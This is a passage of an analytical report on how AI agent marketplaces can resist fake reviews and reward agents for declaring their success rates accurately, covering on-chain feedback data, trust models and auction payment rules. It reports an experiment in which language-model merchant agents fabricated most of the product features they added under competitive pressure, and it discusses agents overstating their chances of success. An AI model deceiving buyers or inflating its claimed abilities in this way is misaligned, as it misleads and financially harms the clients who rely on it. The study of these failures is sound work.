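If these flags are right, favorable reports on Base provide almost no evidence of quality. Suppose 92.6% of the translators' reports are fake and favorable, and the rest are honest. A good translator would then be only 1.03 times as likely as a poor one to get a favorable report. It would be 1.3 times as likely to get ten in a row, compared with 170 times if all the reports were honest.

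But a shared first funder suggests common control without proving it. Thousands of strangers may fund their wallets from the same cryptocurrency exchange. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they don't mention excluding exchanges' wallets, and they report no error rate. Tracing money back through several wallets makes accidental links more likely. The method can also miss cheats, because a careful seller can fund each wallet from a different source.

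Some groups behaved in ways that are very unlikely to be coincidental. On BNB Smart Chain, one wallet funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 feedback records, 74% of the chain's total. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions after that. The percentages in the table probably omit this group because they exclude wallets funded by contracts.

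The coordinated reviewers' motives are less clear. On Ethereum, flagged feedback raised the scores of agents that also had other feedback by a median of 11 points, and it most often went to agents with a valid file and a declared service. This looks like sellers promoting agents that clients might hire. On BNB Smart Chain, however, flagged feedback lowered scores by a median of 9 points, and the 20 reviewers usually gave a 70, which would be an odd choice for someone promoting their own agent. They could be testing software or generating activity for some other reason. Even if they meant no harm, a client should not count them as 20 independent opinions.

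The payment proofs are also hard to interpret. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 713 of the 770 records with payment proof, or 92.6%, the same share as among records without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that attaching proof does not indicate whether feedback is genuine, since nobody verifies it. But 669 of the proofs contained an identifier that led to an actual payment, so more than 600 flagged records cited real payments. The sellers may have paid themselves, or the reviewers may have copied identifiers from other people's payments. The reviewers could also be real customers whose wallets happened to share a funder, in which case the method flagged them wrongly.

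### The cost of a false rating

Leaving feedback cost a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. At the Base price, the 20 perfect scores that would lift the translator's average from 80 to 90 would cost about five cents.

To estimate what a seller could gain, Xiong and colleagues measured payments to agents on Base. Among agents with traceable payments, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one false rating. But past revenue is a poor measure of the gain, because a better score is worth only the extra business it brings. The study doesn't show that clients chose agents by these scores or lost money because of them. Still, one extra $5 lease would more than cover the cost of the manipulation.

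### Checks by independent validators

Checks in ERC-8004's Validation Registry could let clients rely less on other clients' reports, but there is still no good evidence that anyone has deployed the registry on a main network.

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) excluded the Validation Registry because it had too few records. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the registry in late April as running only on test networks, which contradicts the company's other explainer. When the standard's official code repository added the blockchain 0G in June, the announcement from 0G Labs (2026) named only the identity and reputation contracts. Xiong and colleagues still reported no deployment of the registry in their October revision.

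Developers have tried validators on test networks. In the public discussion of the standard by De Rossi and colleagues, one developer described a system in which an agent puts up a deposit and anyone can dispute its result for 24 hours. The two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, and the loser forfeits a deposit. This can settle whether the agent ran a program correctly, but checking a translated lease requires a validator who can judge the translation.

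Another developer in the De Rossi and colleagues discussion, who runs a validator that makes judgments, argued that nobody can objectively penalize a single judgment. The developer proposed instead that validators publish each verdict before the outcome is known and keep a public record of how often they were right. But then the client has to decide whether to trust the validator's record as well as the translator's.

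*ERC-8294*, a draft extension, would let a network of validators replace a single validator, which could take a bribe or collude with the agent. The network is safer only if its members are independent, and a seller that can create fake clients may also be able to create fake validators.

### Medians and limits per reviewer

Using the median instead of the mean stops one extreme rating from controlling the score, but a cheat who submits more than half the ratings can still set the median at will. If the translator has 20 honest ratings, that takes 21 fake ones, which would still cost less than six cents on Base.

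Limiting each reviewer's influence also helps. One reviewer on Base left 1,181 records about the same agent, and a registry could count these as one opinion. A seller could get around this limit by using more wallets, so Xiong and colleagues propose applying it to each group of wallets with a common funder. They also propose extending the ban on self-review to wallets that share a funder with the owner. But if the registry wrongly grouped an exchange's customers together, hundreds of honest clients would share one vote.

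ERC-8004 guards against fake ratings by requiring the client to name the reviewers whose feedback should count. A law firm could name only other firms it knows, so strangers' fake ratings would have no effect. But if none of those firms has used the translator, the law firm gets no score. The standard leaves rating the reviewers to other services, which Xiong and colleagues found don't exist yet.

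### Feedback that requires payment

A registry could accept feedback only from wallets that have paid the agent. This would stop reviewers who have never been customers, but a seller can buy from itself. If a developer uses a second wallet to buy a $5 translation from its own agent, it gets the $5 back and loses only the marketplace's fee and the transaction cost. With a 5% fee, a fake review costs about 25 cents, and 20 of them cost $5. In the earlier example, the poor translator's false claim brought in $706 of extra business, so a $5 cost would hardly discourage fake reviews.

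Weighting feedback by the amount paid gives small purchases less influence. But a seller can reuse the same money for repeated fake purchases, so faking a payment volume of V at a fee rate of φ costs only φV. Faking $1,000 of sales at a 5% fee costs $50. A higher fee would deter more fakes, but honest clients would have to pay it too.

A strict payment rule can also exclude genuine clients. Xiong and colleagues suggest checking that the money reached the wallet the agent declared in its registration. On Base, 668 of the 669 payments they traced went into an escrow account, which holds the money until the job is done. The escrow then pays the agent at another address, and none of those addresses matched a declared wallet. The proposed check would reject all 668 payments, including any real sales.

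A similar problem may arise when the client is a company. In the De Rossi et al. discussion, a developer explained that a regulated custodian often holds the key that signs a company's payments. If the custodian also signs the feedback, the registry records it under the custodian's key instead of the company's identity. A limit per reviewer could then treat many companies that share a custodian as one reviewer.

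### Discounting inaccurate reporters

A client can also judge reviewers by how accurate their past reports were. TRAVOS, one of the two 2006 trust models that *CADMAS-CTX* draws on, compares those reports with what happened when the client hired the agents they covered.

Suppose a reviewer reports that a translator succeeded on 18 of 20 leases. The client looks at its own results with agents that this reviewer rated similarly. From those results, it calculates ρ, the probability that such agents really succeed between 80% and 100% of the time. It then moves the report toward 50%, the estimate it would use with no information:

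adjusted estimate = 0.5 + ρ · (reported estimate − 0.5)

TRAVOS also makes the adjusted estimate less certain, so the report counts as fewer tasks.

| Client's results after similar reports | ρ | The 20-task report counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 9 successes in 10 | 0.68 | About 6 tasks |
| No earlier results | 0.20 | About 1 task |
| 4 successes in 10 | 0.002 | Almost nothing |

This limits what fake reviewers can achieve. If a seller creates 100 new wallets and each reports 18 successes in 20, a client with no other information would estimate the translator's success rate at about 70%. Adding more wallets would raise the estimate to no more than about 71%. The honest agent B from earlier, with a 75% success rate, would still rank higher.

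The main difficulty is getting enough results for each reviewer. The average reviewer on Ethereum left about five records covering two or three agents, so a client would rarely have hired ten agents on the same reviewer's advice. The registry could pool many clients' results or compare reports with its own test tasks. Even then, a seller could use a wallet to leave accurate reports about other agents, build up trust, and then lie about its own. Another approach is to pay reviewers in ways that make honesty worthwhile, but whether this works depends on the payment rule.

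### Honest disagreement

Honest reports can disagree because clients' standards differ. Suppose firms that only want the gist of a lease accept 95% of the translator's work, while firms about to sign accept 70%. To a client that wants the gist, a report from a firm about to sign will look too pessimistic, and TRAVOS would discount it just as it would a dishonest one.

This protects the client from a misleading number, but it also discards useful information. A client who knows that a reviewer's reports are always 25 points too low can correct them by adding 25 points, which isn't possible when a reviewer's errors follow no pattern.

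Medians can hide honest disagreement. Suppose 12 clients with typed leases rate the translator 90, and eight with scanned leases rate it 40. The mean is 70, but the median is 90, which gives no sign of the eight low ratings that the next client with a scanned lease needs to see. A filter that removes unusual ratings as suspicious would hide those ratings too.

Separate scores for each type of task and client standard would avoid some of this. If the registry can't collect that information, it should at least show the distribution of ratings. Two clusters, one at 90 and one at 40, suggest that the translator suits some clients and not others.

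### Rating inflation

Ratings can also be too high without fake accounts. Suppose every satisfied client leaves a report, but only a quarter of dissatisfied clients do. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks would have a recorded success rate of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) = 86%, and one that succeeds on 90% would have 97%. The difference between them shrinks from 30 points to under 12, so a client needs many more reports to tell them apart.

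Language-model clients may also make the performance record less reliable, because models tend to accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A client that would have made the same translation errors, for example, would mistakenly leave a favorable report on a bad translation.

Ratings on ERC-8004 are bunched together, but fake and automated feedback makes it hard to tell how much of this comes from honest reviewers being generous. On Ethereum, the most common score was 100. On BNB Smart Chain, all 5,309 "personality" ratings fell between 65 and 95, and a score of 70 was only the median.

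Xiong and colleagues also compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. The correlation between the two sets was 0.05, so an agent's rating on one blockchain barely helped predict its rating on the other. The correlation may be low partly because the BNB Smart Chain scores varied so little. Reviewers on the two blockchains also rated different things.

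A registry can reduce rating inflation by asking clients whether they accepted the work, which leaves less room for generosity than a score out of 100. It can also publish how many paid tasks received no report, so that clients can see how incomplete the record is. If the same client has rated several agents, the registry can compare those ratings, because even a generous client should rate its best agent above its worst.

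### Limiting losses with AgentValve

*AgentValve* (October 2026) limits how much money clients can lose to dishonest agents, rather than trying to produce an accurate score. It represents trust as a network of links, each with a dollar limit. A client can pay an agent only if links with enough unused capacity connect them.

Suppose a law firm trusts a partner firm up to $50, and the partner trusts the lease translator up to $30. The law firm can then pay the translator up to $30 through this connection. When it orders a $5 translation, the system sends the payment and reserves $5 on both links. What happens next depends on the law firm's feedback:

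| Feedback | Effect on the links |
|---|---|
| Positive | Releases the $5 and creates a direct $5 link from the law firm to the translator |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Releases the $5 |
| Negative | Permanently removes $5 from both links |

The translator's developer could create 10,000 fake clients that praise and pay one another, but the law firm's limit would still be $30, because no honest client has extended trust to the fakes. In the paper's simulations, rules that counted positive feedback allowed payments to grow in proportion to the number of fake identities, while the limit under *AgentValve*'s rule stayed the same even with 10,000 fakes. The simulations confirm that the software follows the rule, but they don't test how often honest clients would trust a fake agent by mistake.

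The network starts from a set of participants that the system assumes are honest. A new agent pays a nonrefundable entry fee for its first link from one of them, at one dollar per dollar of capacity. It can then gain more capacity by doing good work.

This limit caps the money at risk at any one time, not total losses. An agent could complete ten $5 jobs honestly, gain $50 of direct trust from a client, and then cheat on a $50 job. Slow discovery is an even bigger problem for translations. If the law firm doesn't notice a mistranslated clause before the feedback deadline, the system releases the reserved capacity as if nothing had gone wrong, and the translator can repeat the error with other clients. A longer deadline would help, but it would also tie up honest clients' capacity longer.

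Dishonest clients can do harm too, by paying honest agents and then leaving negative feedback, which destroys capacity that others need. *AgentValve* limits this damage to a fixed multiple of what the clients have paid honest agents, and the multiple grows with the number of links a payment may cross. But refunds can return the clients' money without removing the capacity it created, so an attack may cost less. Dishonest clients can also repeatedly reserve capacity and let the deadline pass, which blocks other clients' payments without any negative feedback.

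*AgentValve* would also currently block many honest payments. The researchers built a network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. For 44 of them, no route had enough capacity. Between 13 and 50 payments went through, depending on how strictly the system limited routes. In a much denser artificial network, nearly all payments went through, so the system could become practical if the market grows. Until then, a law firm might be unable to hire a good translator because nobody it trusts has hired that translator before.

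## Payments and penalties that reward accurate declarations

AgentValve limits what a dishonest agent can take from its clients, but it gives developers no reason to write accurate cards. A payment rule can give them one if agents expect to earn less by overstating their chances of success than by stating them accurately. Researchers developed such a rule in the 2000s. It is sound in theory, but it requires agents that can pay for their failures and clients that can detect those failures.

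### The rendering task

*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of a film company that needs some images rendered. The finished images are worth 300 to the company, and failed work is worth nothing. Each agent bears its own cost whether or not it succeeds.

| | Cost | Chance of success | Expected value minus cost |
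|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Agent 2 | 150 | 0.9 | 120 |
| Agent 3 | 200 | 1.0 | 100 |

Agent 2 is the best choice, but only the agents know these costs and chances. Suppose the company asks the agents to declare them and holds a second-price auction. It hires the agent with the highest declared surplus (expected value minus cost) and pays it the declared expected value of its work minus the second-highest declared surplus. If everyone tells the truth, agent 2 receives 270 − 100 = 170 and makes a profit of 20.

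Agent 1 can do better by claiming certain success. Its declared surplus rises to 200, so it wins and receives 300 − 120 = 180, for a profit of 80. The company gets usable images only half the time, so it loses 30 on average. Second-price auctions normally give bidders no reason to lie because a winner's own bid doesn't affect its price, but here the payment rises with the winner's declared chance of success.

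### Paying after the outcome

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, solve this by waiting to see whether the task succeeds. The company still hires the agent with the highest declared surplus, but the payment is now

V − B if the agent succeeds

−B if it fails

V is the value of the finished task, and B is the highest surplus that any other agent declared, or zero if none was positive. A negative payment is a charge.

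If agent 1 claims certainty now, B is 120. The agent receives 180 when it succeeds and pays 120 when it fails, so it receives 30 on average. Its cost is 100, so it loses 70 on average. If agent 2 is truthful, B is 100, and the agent receives 200 nine times in ten and pays 100 otherwise. It receives 170 on average, and its expected profit is still 20.

An agent with cost c and true chance of success p has an expected profit, if it wins, of

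p(V − B) + (1 − p)(−B) − c = pV − c − B

A winning agent's profit is its true surplus minus B, its best rival's declared surplus. The agent's own declaration affects whether it wins but not how much it earns if it does. It therefore wants to win exactly when its true surplus is higher than B, which is when a truthful declaration wins. Overstating can only add jobs that lose money, while an agent that understates risks missing profitable jobs and gains nothing. If agent 2 declared 80%, for example, its declared surplus would fall to 90, agent 3 would win, and agent 2 would lose its profit of 20.

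The rule also discourages agents from reducing quality after they win. If agent 2 switched to a cheaper model that succeeds 60% of the time, its expected payment would fall by 0.3 × 300 = 90, so switching would be profitable only if it saved more than 90.

The declared probability may still be wrong. Agent 2 could claim certainty and nothing would change, because it would still win and B would be the same. The rule gives agents no reason to prefer a false declaration, but it doesn't always penalize one. Under this rule, the choice of agent is therefore more reliable than the winner's stated probability, which a registry shouldn't copy onto the agent's card.

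### Who judges success

Porter's rule assumes that both sides agree on whether the task succeeded. If the client alone decides, it has a strong reason to lie. When agent 2 succeeds, an honest company pays 200 for work worth 300 and is 100 better off. If it falsely reports a failure, it keeps the images, collects 100 from the agent and is 400 better off. Ramchurn and colleagues expect clients to report honestly to avoid bankrupting an agent they will want to hire again. This may deter a film company with regular orders from lying, but not a client that needs only one lease translated.

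A model could judge the work instead. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) adapts Porter's rule to a market where language-model providers bid to answer each query and an imperfect judge decides who gets paid. A provider profits most by bidding according to the chance that the judge will accept its answer, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right. If a translator gets 60% of leases right but the judge accepts 90% because the English reads well, the most profitable bid is based on 90%. Chen and colleagues prove that the value lost is at most proportional to the combined size of the judge's and the bidders' errors.

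Another test of the auction used recorded answers from 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The auction gave the best balance of quality and cost on all six benchmarks, though sometimes by very little. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 0.785, compared with 0.783 for the best existing method. The bidders were small prediction programs that always bid their own estimates. The test therefore shows that the auction can choose models well when bids are sincere, but not that real sellers would bid sincerely.

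### Charges that agents cannot pay

Honest agents also pay for failures. Agent 2 earns 50 when it succeeds but loses 250 when it fails, because it pays the charge of 100 plus its own cost of 150. It makes 20 per task on average but has a 26% chance of a net loss after ten tasks. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that agents may end up with large losses.

Removing the charge would usually defeat the purpose. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, the 2002 conference version of Porter and colleagues' paper, points out that if the work costs nothing, any rule that never charges agents leads all of them to claim certainty. In the rendering example, the cost of the work would still narrowly deter agent 1, which would spend 100 to receive 90 on average. But an agent that spends only a few cents translating a lease would risk almost nothing by trying.

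If an agent can re-register under a new identity, it can avoid the charge by disappearing after a failure. Someone therefore has to collect the money in advance, and Chen and colleagues suggest that each provider keep a prefunded reserve. Like an entry fee, this requirement excludes good agents whose developers have little money.

A client could reduce the burden in two ways. If it can verify an agent's costs afterwards, it can scale the payments down without losing the incentive for honesty. That might work for agents running on a company's own servers, but a remote agent's costs are hard to check. The client could also reward honesty instead of punishing dishonesty. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) constructs a case in which a tiny chance of a second, very well-paid task makes truthful reporting worthwhile. The agent then needs no reserve, but it has to trust the client to pay the rare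 large reward.

### Agents that misjudge their own chances

If agent 1 is honest but wrongly believes it is certain to succeed, it makes the same bid as it would if it were dishonest, and also loses 70 on average. This kind of overconfidence is common among language-model agents. Penalties can't deter it, but Porter's rule changes who pays for the mistake.

| Average result when agent 1 claims certainty | Company | Agent 1 |
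|---|---|---|
| Auction that trusts declarations | −30 | +80 |
| Porter's rule | +120 | −70 |

In both cases the work produces 70 less value than agent 2 would have. Under Porter's rule, agent 1 bears the whole loss, while the company gets 120 whether the task succeeds or fails. This gives agent 1's developer a good reason to test the agent. If the developer learned that the true success rate was 50%, it would stop bidding on such tasks and save 70 on each.

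Language models may also lack the fixed preferences that truthful auctions require. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that if a model's preferences depend on its prompt, there is some combination of prompts for which a standard truthful auction rewards a false report. This is a serious problem if the model decides what an outcome is worth. It matters much less if a developer keeps the profits and uses ordinary code to calculate bids from measured costs and success rates.

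### Tasks that depend on each other

Porter's rule becomes expensive when a client needs several tasks done and one is useless without the others. Suppose a translated lease is worth $10, and one agent has to read the scan before another can translate it. If no one else can do either job, the whole $10 depends on each agent. With negligible costs and certain success, the client therefore pays each of them $10, spending $20 to get $10 of value. Porter and colleagues prove that no rule can prevent such losses in general while also keeping agents honest, choosing the best agents and ensuring that honest agents don't expect to lose money.

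If one task can't start until another succeeds, an agent's profit also depends on whether the other agents told the truth. A translator that relies on a scanner's false claim could lose money over a failure it didn't cause. Porter and colleagues adapt the rule to this case, but under their version an agent does best by being honest only if all the others are honest too.

### Adding other agents' assessments

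Ramchurn and colleagues extend Porter's rule so that each agent also assesses the other agents' chances of success. This could correct for an agent that misjudges its own work or has a lower standard for success than the client. In their example, the client averages the assessments, the work costs nothing, and success is worth 1.

| | Agent 1's chance of success | Agent 2's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
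| According to agent 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| According to agent 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Agent 2 should win, but under a simple extension of Porter's rule, agent 1 can gain by claiming that agent 2 has no chance of success. The false report lowers agent 2's average to 0.3, so agent 1 wins. The client calculates B without agent 1's reports, so the only remaining assessment of agent 2 is its own, 0.6. Agent 1's expected profit is therefore 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, compared with nothing if it had reported honestly.

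Ramchurn and colleagues remove this temptation by making every agent's payment depend on the outcome, even if the agent wasn't hired. If the task succeeds, each unhired agent receives the task's value minus both the hired agent's declared cost and a constant B. If the task fails, each unhired agent pays that cost plus B. An agent's own reports don't affect its B, so its expected profit is highest when the client chooses the best agent.

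In one version of the example, every assessment is between 0.6 and 0.8 and B is 0.6. Each agent receives 0.4 if the task succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails. With an 80% chance of success, each makes 0.2 on average, and the client keeps half of the expected value of 0.8. But an agent that only gave an opinion has to pay when another agent fails, and few reviewers would accept that. Setting B to zero would remove the charge in this example, but the client would have to pay every assessor the full value of each successful task.

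Ramchurn and colleagues prove that under their rule agents do best by reporting honestly, that the client chooses the best agents, and that with a suitable B no honest agent expects to lose by taking part. The strongest version of the proof assumes that agents take one another's assessments at face value. Otherwise, honesty is best only if the others are honest too. The proof also considers one agent at a time, so it doesn't cover a seller that controls several assessors.

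The calculation is easy for a single task because the client only compares the agents' scores. It becomes very slow when many clients request bundles of tasks. Ramchurn and colleagues show that this problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. With 20 clients and 15 agents, their program took up to 34 seconds for five tasks, 40 minutes for eight and three days for ten. Modern computers are faster, but the time still grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

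### The condition for truthful reporting

Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, identify when rules that pay after the outcome keep agents honest. The value each participant places on the work must change linearly with each agent's chance of success, so that an increase from 50% to 60% is worth as much as an increase from 90% to 100%. This is a form of risk neutrality. A law firm that would pay extra for near-certainty doesn't meet the condition. Zhao and colleagues prove that without it, there are always situations in which someone gains by misreporting.

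They state a similar condition for combining assessments, which is that the combined estimate must change linearly with each assessment when the others stay the same. A weighted average meets this condition, but a median doesn't. The condition contradicts Ramchurn and colleagues, who say their rule works with any method of combining assessments.

Zhao and colleagues omit the proof of this part, and their condition looks too strict for a single task. An agent's expected payment depends on the combined estimate, however the client calculated it, so the agent still does best by helping the client choose well. A registry could use a weighted average to avoid the question of whether the condition is necessary, but it would lose a median's protection against a few extreme ratings.

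### The merchant experiment

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties on language models that wrote product listings. In each simulated market, 30 merchants competed over several rounds. Each model saw only some of a product's true features and could add others. The researchers counted an added feature as a fabrication if the product's full record didn't support it. The models were Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, all fairly old by late 2026.

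Telling the merchants to be honest didn't work well. With the standard instruction and competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false. Of six wordings of the instruction, only a warning about the reputation penalty made a large difference, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The platform in the experiment never sees the products' records. It sees only the share of buyers who complain, some of them by mistake. After each round, it lowers a merchant's reputation by

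s · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, r is the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, and s sets the overall strength of the penalty. The threshold τ was about 7.5%, so a merchant with a 7% complaint rate lost nothing. The factor λ was about 3.6, which made the penalty 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with none. The reason for the difference is that buyers may examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and so complain less often when it lies. Reputation recovers gradually between penalties, and merchants with lower reputations sell less.

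The platform can set τ without knowing which claims are true. Honest merchants receive only mistaken complaints, so the lowest complaint rates show roughly how common mistaken complaints are. The platform then sets τ somewhat higher. This works as long as there are enough honest merchants to reveal the normal rate. The platform can't measure λ in the same way, because it doesn't know which buyers were misled. Yang and colleagues derived λ from an assumption about how much less often buyers complain about trusted merchants.

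| Penalty rule | Sales that an honest merchant keeps |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Constant penalty for each complaint | 91% |
| Beta reputation, based on all past outcomes | 96% |
| Yang and colleagues' rule without the threshold | 89% |
| Yang and colleagues' full rule | 100% |

The full rule also gave the best overall result for all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest merchants' lost sales. Much of the benefit to buyers came from liars losing sales.

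The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants lied. They fabricated far less only when the researchers also added a short note to a merchant's instructions after its reputation fell. The note told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them, without mentioning honesty. Fabrication returned if the researchers removed the note once the merchant's reputation recovered. When they kept the note in place, the share of false additions fell by about 60 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A general note added at the same moments had almost no effect.

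Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. But they also report that when the note appeared every round, merchants became more honest even if they lost nothing by lying. The wording of the note may therefore explain much of the increase in honesty. In an open registry, the developer controls the agent's instructions and could leave the note out. The developer might also respond to lost sales without any note, but the experiment didn't test this.

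The rule also works only if misled buyers complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones. In Yang and colleagues' calculations, a perfectly calculating liar that kept its complaints just below the threshold misled 2.3% of buyers under normal conditions, and 12.5% when mistaken complaints were four times as common. With translated leases, misled and satisfied buyers could easily complain at about the same rate, because many mistakes go unnoticed. The experiment also didn't test colluding merchants or a live market.

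### Escrow and deposits

With escrow, a third party holds the client's payment until the client accepts the work. An agent that fails loses its fee and its own costs, but nothing more. If the fee is F and the cost is c, it pays to accept any task for which

p > c / F

A translator that charges $5 and spends 10 cents per lease would therefore accept any job with more than a 2% chance of success. Escrow protects the client's money if the client spots the failure in time, but it gives an agent with low running costs almost no reason to declare its abilities accurately.

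A deposit that the agent forfeits when it fails changes this. With a deposit of D, accepting the task pays only if

p > (c + D) / (F + D)

If the translator has to put up $20, it needs a chance of success above 80%. The client doesn't have to ask for a probability, because an agent that accepts these terms is acting as if its chance is at least that high. But an overconfident agent will also accept them.

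Porter's rule works like a deposit scheme in which the auction sets the fee and the deposit. Agent 2's terms were equivalent to a fee of 200 and a deposit of 100. The company could have offered those terms to everyone, and agent 1 would have declined because it would have needed a 67% chance of success. But without the bids, the company would have had to guess the right amounts. With a fee of 200, a deposit above 300 would have made agent 2 decline too.

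### Scoring rules for stated probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a way of paying for forecasts under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by stating its true belief. A common version charges k times the square of the error. If an agent states a probability q and its true chance is p, its expected charge is

k · [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]

This is lowest when q equals p. Unlike Porter's rule, it rewards an accurate number as well as a good choice of agent.

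The guarantee holds only if the forecast affects nothing else. Suppose the film company keeps the auction that treats declarations as accurate and adds a scoring charge with k = 160. Agent 1 no longer gains by claiming certainty, because its expected charge of 80 cancels its profit of 80. But agent 2 would make 34 by claiming certainty and only 5.60 by telling the truth, because the higher claim raises its payment more than its charge.

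Scoring rules therefore work best when a registry collects forecasts separately from hiring. For example, it could ask an agent to estimate its chance of success after a client has hired it at a fixed price. The registry would have to keep those forecasts out of future hiring decisions, or agents would have a reason to inflate them again. Hathidara trained a small model to state accurate confidence without facing this problem, because the model wasn't competing for work.

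### Peer prediction for reviewers

Peer prediction applies a similar idea to reviewers whose reports nobody can check. Ramchurn and colleagues describe it as rewarding reviewers according to how well their reports match their peers'. In one form, the registry uses each report to predict what another client of the same agent will report, then scores the prediction.

Suppose half of all translators succeed on 92% of leases and the other half on 55%. The next client has a 78% chance of seeing a success if the previous client reports a success, and a 61% chance if the previous client reports a failure. With a squared-error charge of at most $1, a client that saw a success expects to lose only about 3 cents by reporting a failure. To outweigh a $5 bribe, the maximum charge would have to be about $160.

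Checking the work is even harder to reward. A client that reports success without reading the translation expects to lose less than a cent compared with one that checks and reports honestly. If checking takes $10 worth of effort, the maximum charge would have to be about $1,200 to make checking worthwhile. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) studies how to get agents to do such work for the lowest payment, but its guarantee of honesty also assumes that the other agents are honest.

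Reviewers can also agree to lie. If they all report success every time, the predictions come true more often and they earn more than they would by being honest. A seller that controls most of the reviewers could therefore collect the rewards meant for honesty by having them all praise its agent.

### What agent marketplaces use today

| Method | What a failure costs the agent | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
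| Escrow | Its fee and its own costs | Payments on a public blockchain |
| Deposit | The deposit as well | A system on a test network |
| Porter's rule | A charge that depends on rival bids | Proofs and simulations |
| Scoring rule | A charge that depends on its stated confidence | Training of a small model |
| Peer prediction | Nothing, since it applies to reviewers | Proofs |

Escrow has the clearest evidence of use. It handled nearly all of the payments that Xiong and colleagues traced on Base, though some of those payments may not have been for real sales.

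There is less evidence for deposits. The dispute system from the ERC-8004 discussion ran on a test network. It is unclear how many live marketplaces require a deposit, or whether any agent marketplace uses scoring rules or peer prediction.

Porter's rule doesn't seem to be widely used by services that choose a language model for each query, the closest existing business. Chen and colleagues report that commercial services such as OpenRouter and Requesty still mostly predict each model's performance themselves instead of asking providers to state their chances of success in a bid.
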